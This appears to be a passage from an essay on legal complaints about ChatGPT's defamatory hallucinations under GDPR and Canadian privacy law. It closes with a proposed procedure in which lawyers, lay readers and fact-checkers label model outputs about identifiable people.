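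Warnings are also treated differently here. They helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim in Georgia, but noyb treats OpenAI's statement that outputs may be inaccurate as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law. A noyb lawyer, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, said that "a tiny disclaimer" clearly wasn't enough. That is a sensible reading of a duty to keep data accurate, since a warning doesn't correct the data. It is less clear how far a developer can reasonably be expected to correct a model.

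OpenAI said it could not correct the birthday but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Binns and Edwards report that ChatGPT told people the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff was dead. After he asked for erasure, OpenAI apparently put a filter on his name. He called this inadequate and demanded the deletion of whole models. Binns and Edwards explain that filtering prompts for a name isn't enough because users can phrase a question in endless ways and the model's answers vary. To check whether a correction worked, a tester should therefore ask about the person indirectly as well as by name.

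Regulators and scholars also disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that models hold only fragments of language, such as "Mü" and "ller", and not information about a particular Mia Müller. Binns and Edwards reply that some models represent "Müller" as a single unit, and that the surrounding words often show which Müller is meant. Their argument is persuasive for people who appear often in the training data, and they concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no online presence. The dispute affects what a regulator can order more than it affects labelling, because a labeller judges the answer on the screen.

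In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed Holmen's case as pending. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, although noyb had argued in its complaint that OpenAI's small Dublin office made no substantial decisions about the model. ChatGPT no longer produces the story when someone asks about Holmen, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's access to web search. noyb also says in its complaint that the original conversation still exists.

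The case could end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns another complaint against OpenAI, from a person who wanted to see the data the company held about them. OpenAI supplied a copy in October 2024, but the complainant was still dissatisfied. In November OpenAI said that it had no index of people in its training material, and promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. The Commission asked the complainant to reply if this was not enough, received no answer, and treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. The record contains no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

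Canadian regulators did reach findings under their own privacy laws, which one federal and three provincial authorities published in May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They found, among other things, that OpenAI had produced factual inaccuracies about individuals, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*. They also said that safeguards in the current models had improved accuracy and made corrections easier, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

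### Who should answer which question

A developer could combine the legal questions, lay readers and the accuracy check as follows.

1. A lawyer writes the guideline. It states which rule applies to hints, how to treat repeated accusations, how serious a charge must be and whose disapproval counts.
2. A model sorts the outputs and passes on every answer that makes a claim about an identifiable person. People check a random sample of what it leaves out.
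3. Lay readers see the whole answer as a user would, including the question and any warning. They write down what it tells them about the person, and then how sure they would be that it is true. A second group sees the same answer without the warning.
4. A model groups the readers' sentences into possible imputations. A lawyer, who can also see the original sentences, keeps the ones a reasonable reader could take from the text, words them precisely and gives each a level. For hints, a second lawyer does this independently.
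5. The lawyer marks accusations of serious crime as damaging straight away. For other charges, lay readers say whether they would think less of the person or treat them differently, and whether most people would. The lawyer then applies the threshold in the guideline.
6. A fact-checker checks the stated facts and the imputation separately, and can answer "true", "false" or "can't tell". A false detail with no damaging imputation gets an accuracy label only.
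7. The developer combines the answers by a rule that it fixed beforehand, and keeps the individual answers on file.

The sample in step 2 matters because nobody will later see the outputs the model discards. Suppose the model passes on 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people check 300 of the other 9,000. If they find three damaging statements, the best estimate is that the model missed about 90. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 260, so a developer who needs a more precise estimate has to check more outputs.

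Judging the output about Solm would take most of the steps. Some readers might write that she is after Hale's money, and others that Hale seems unwell. The lawyers would decide whether the first reading is reasonable and, if they kept it, would probably put it at level 2. The fact-checker would confirm the dates, then look for anything Solm had done to influence the will. If the fact-checker found that Hale had left everything to a lifeboat charity and had never discussed the will with her, the record would read: "Grounds to suspect Solm of manipulating Hale for money; level 2; damaging; stated facts true; imputation false."
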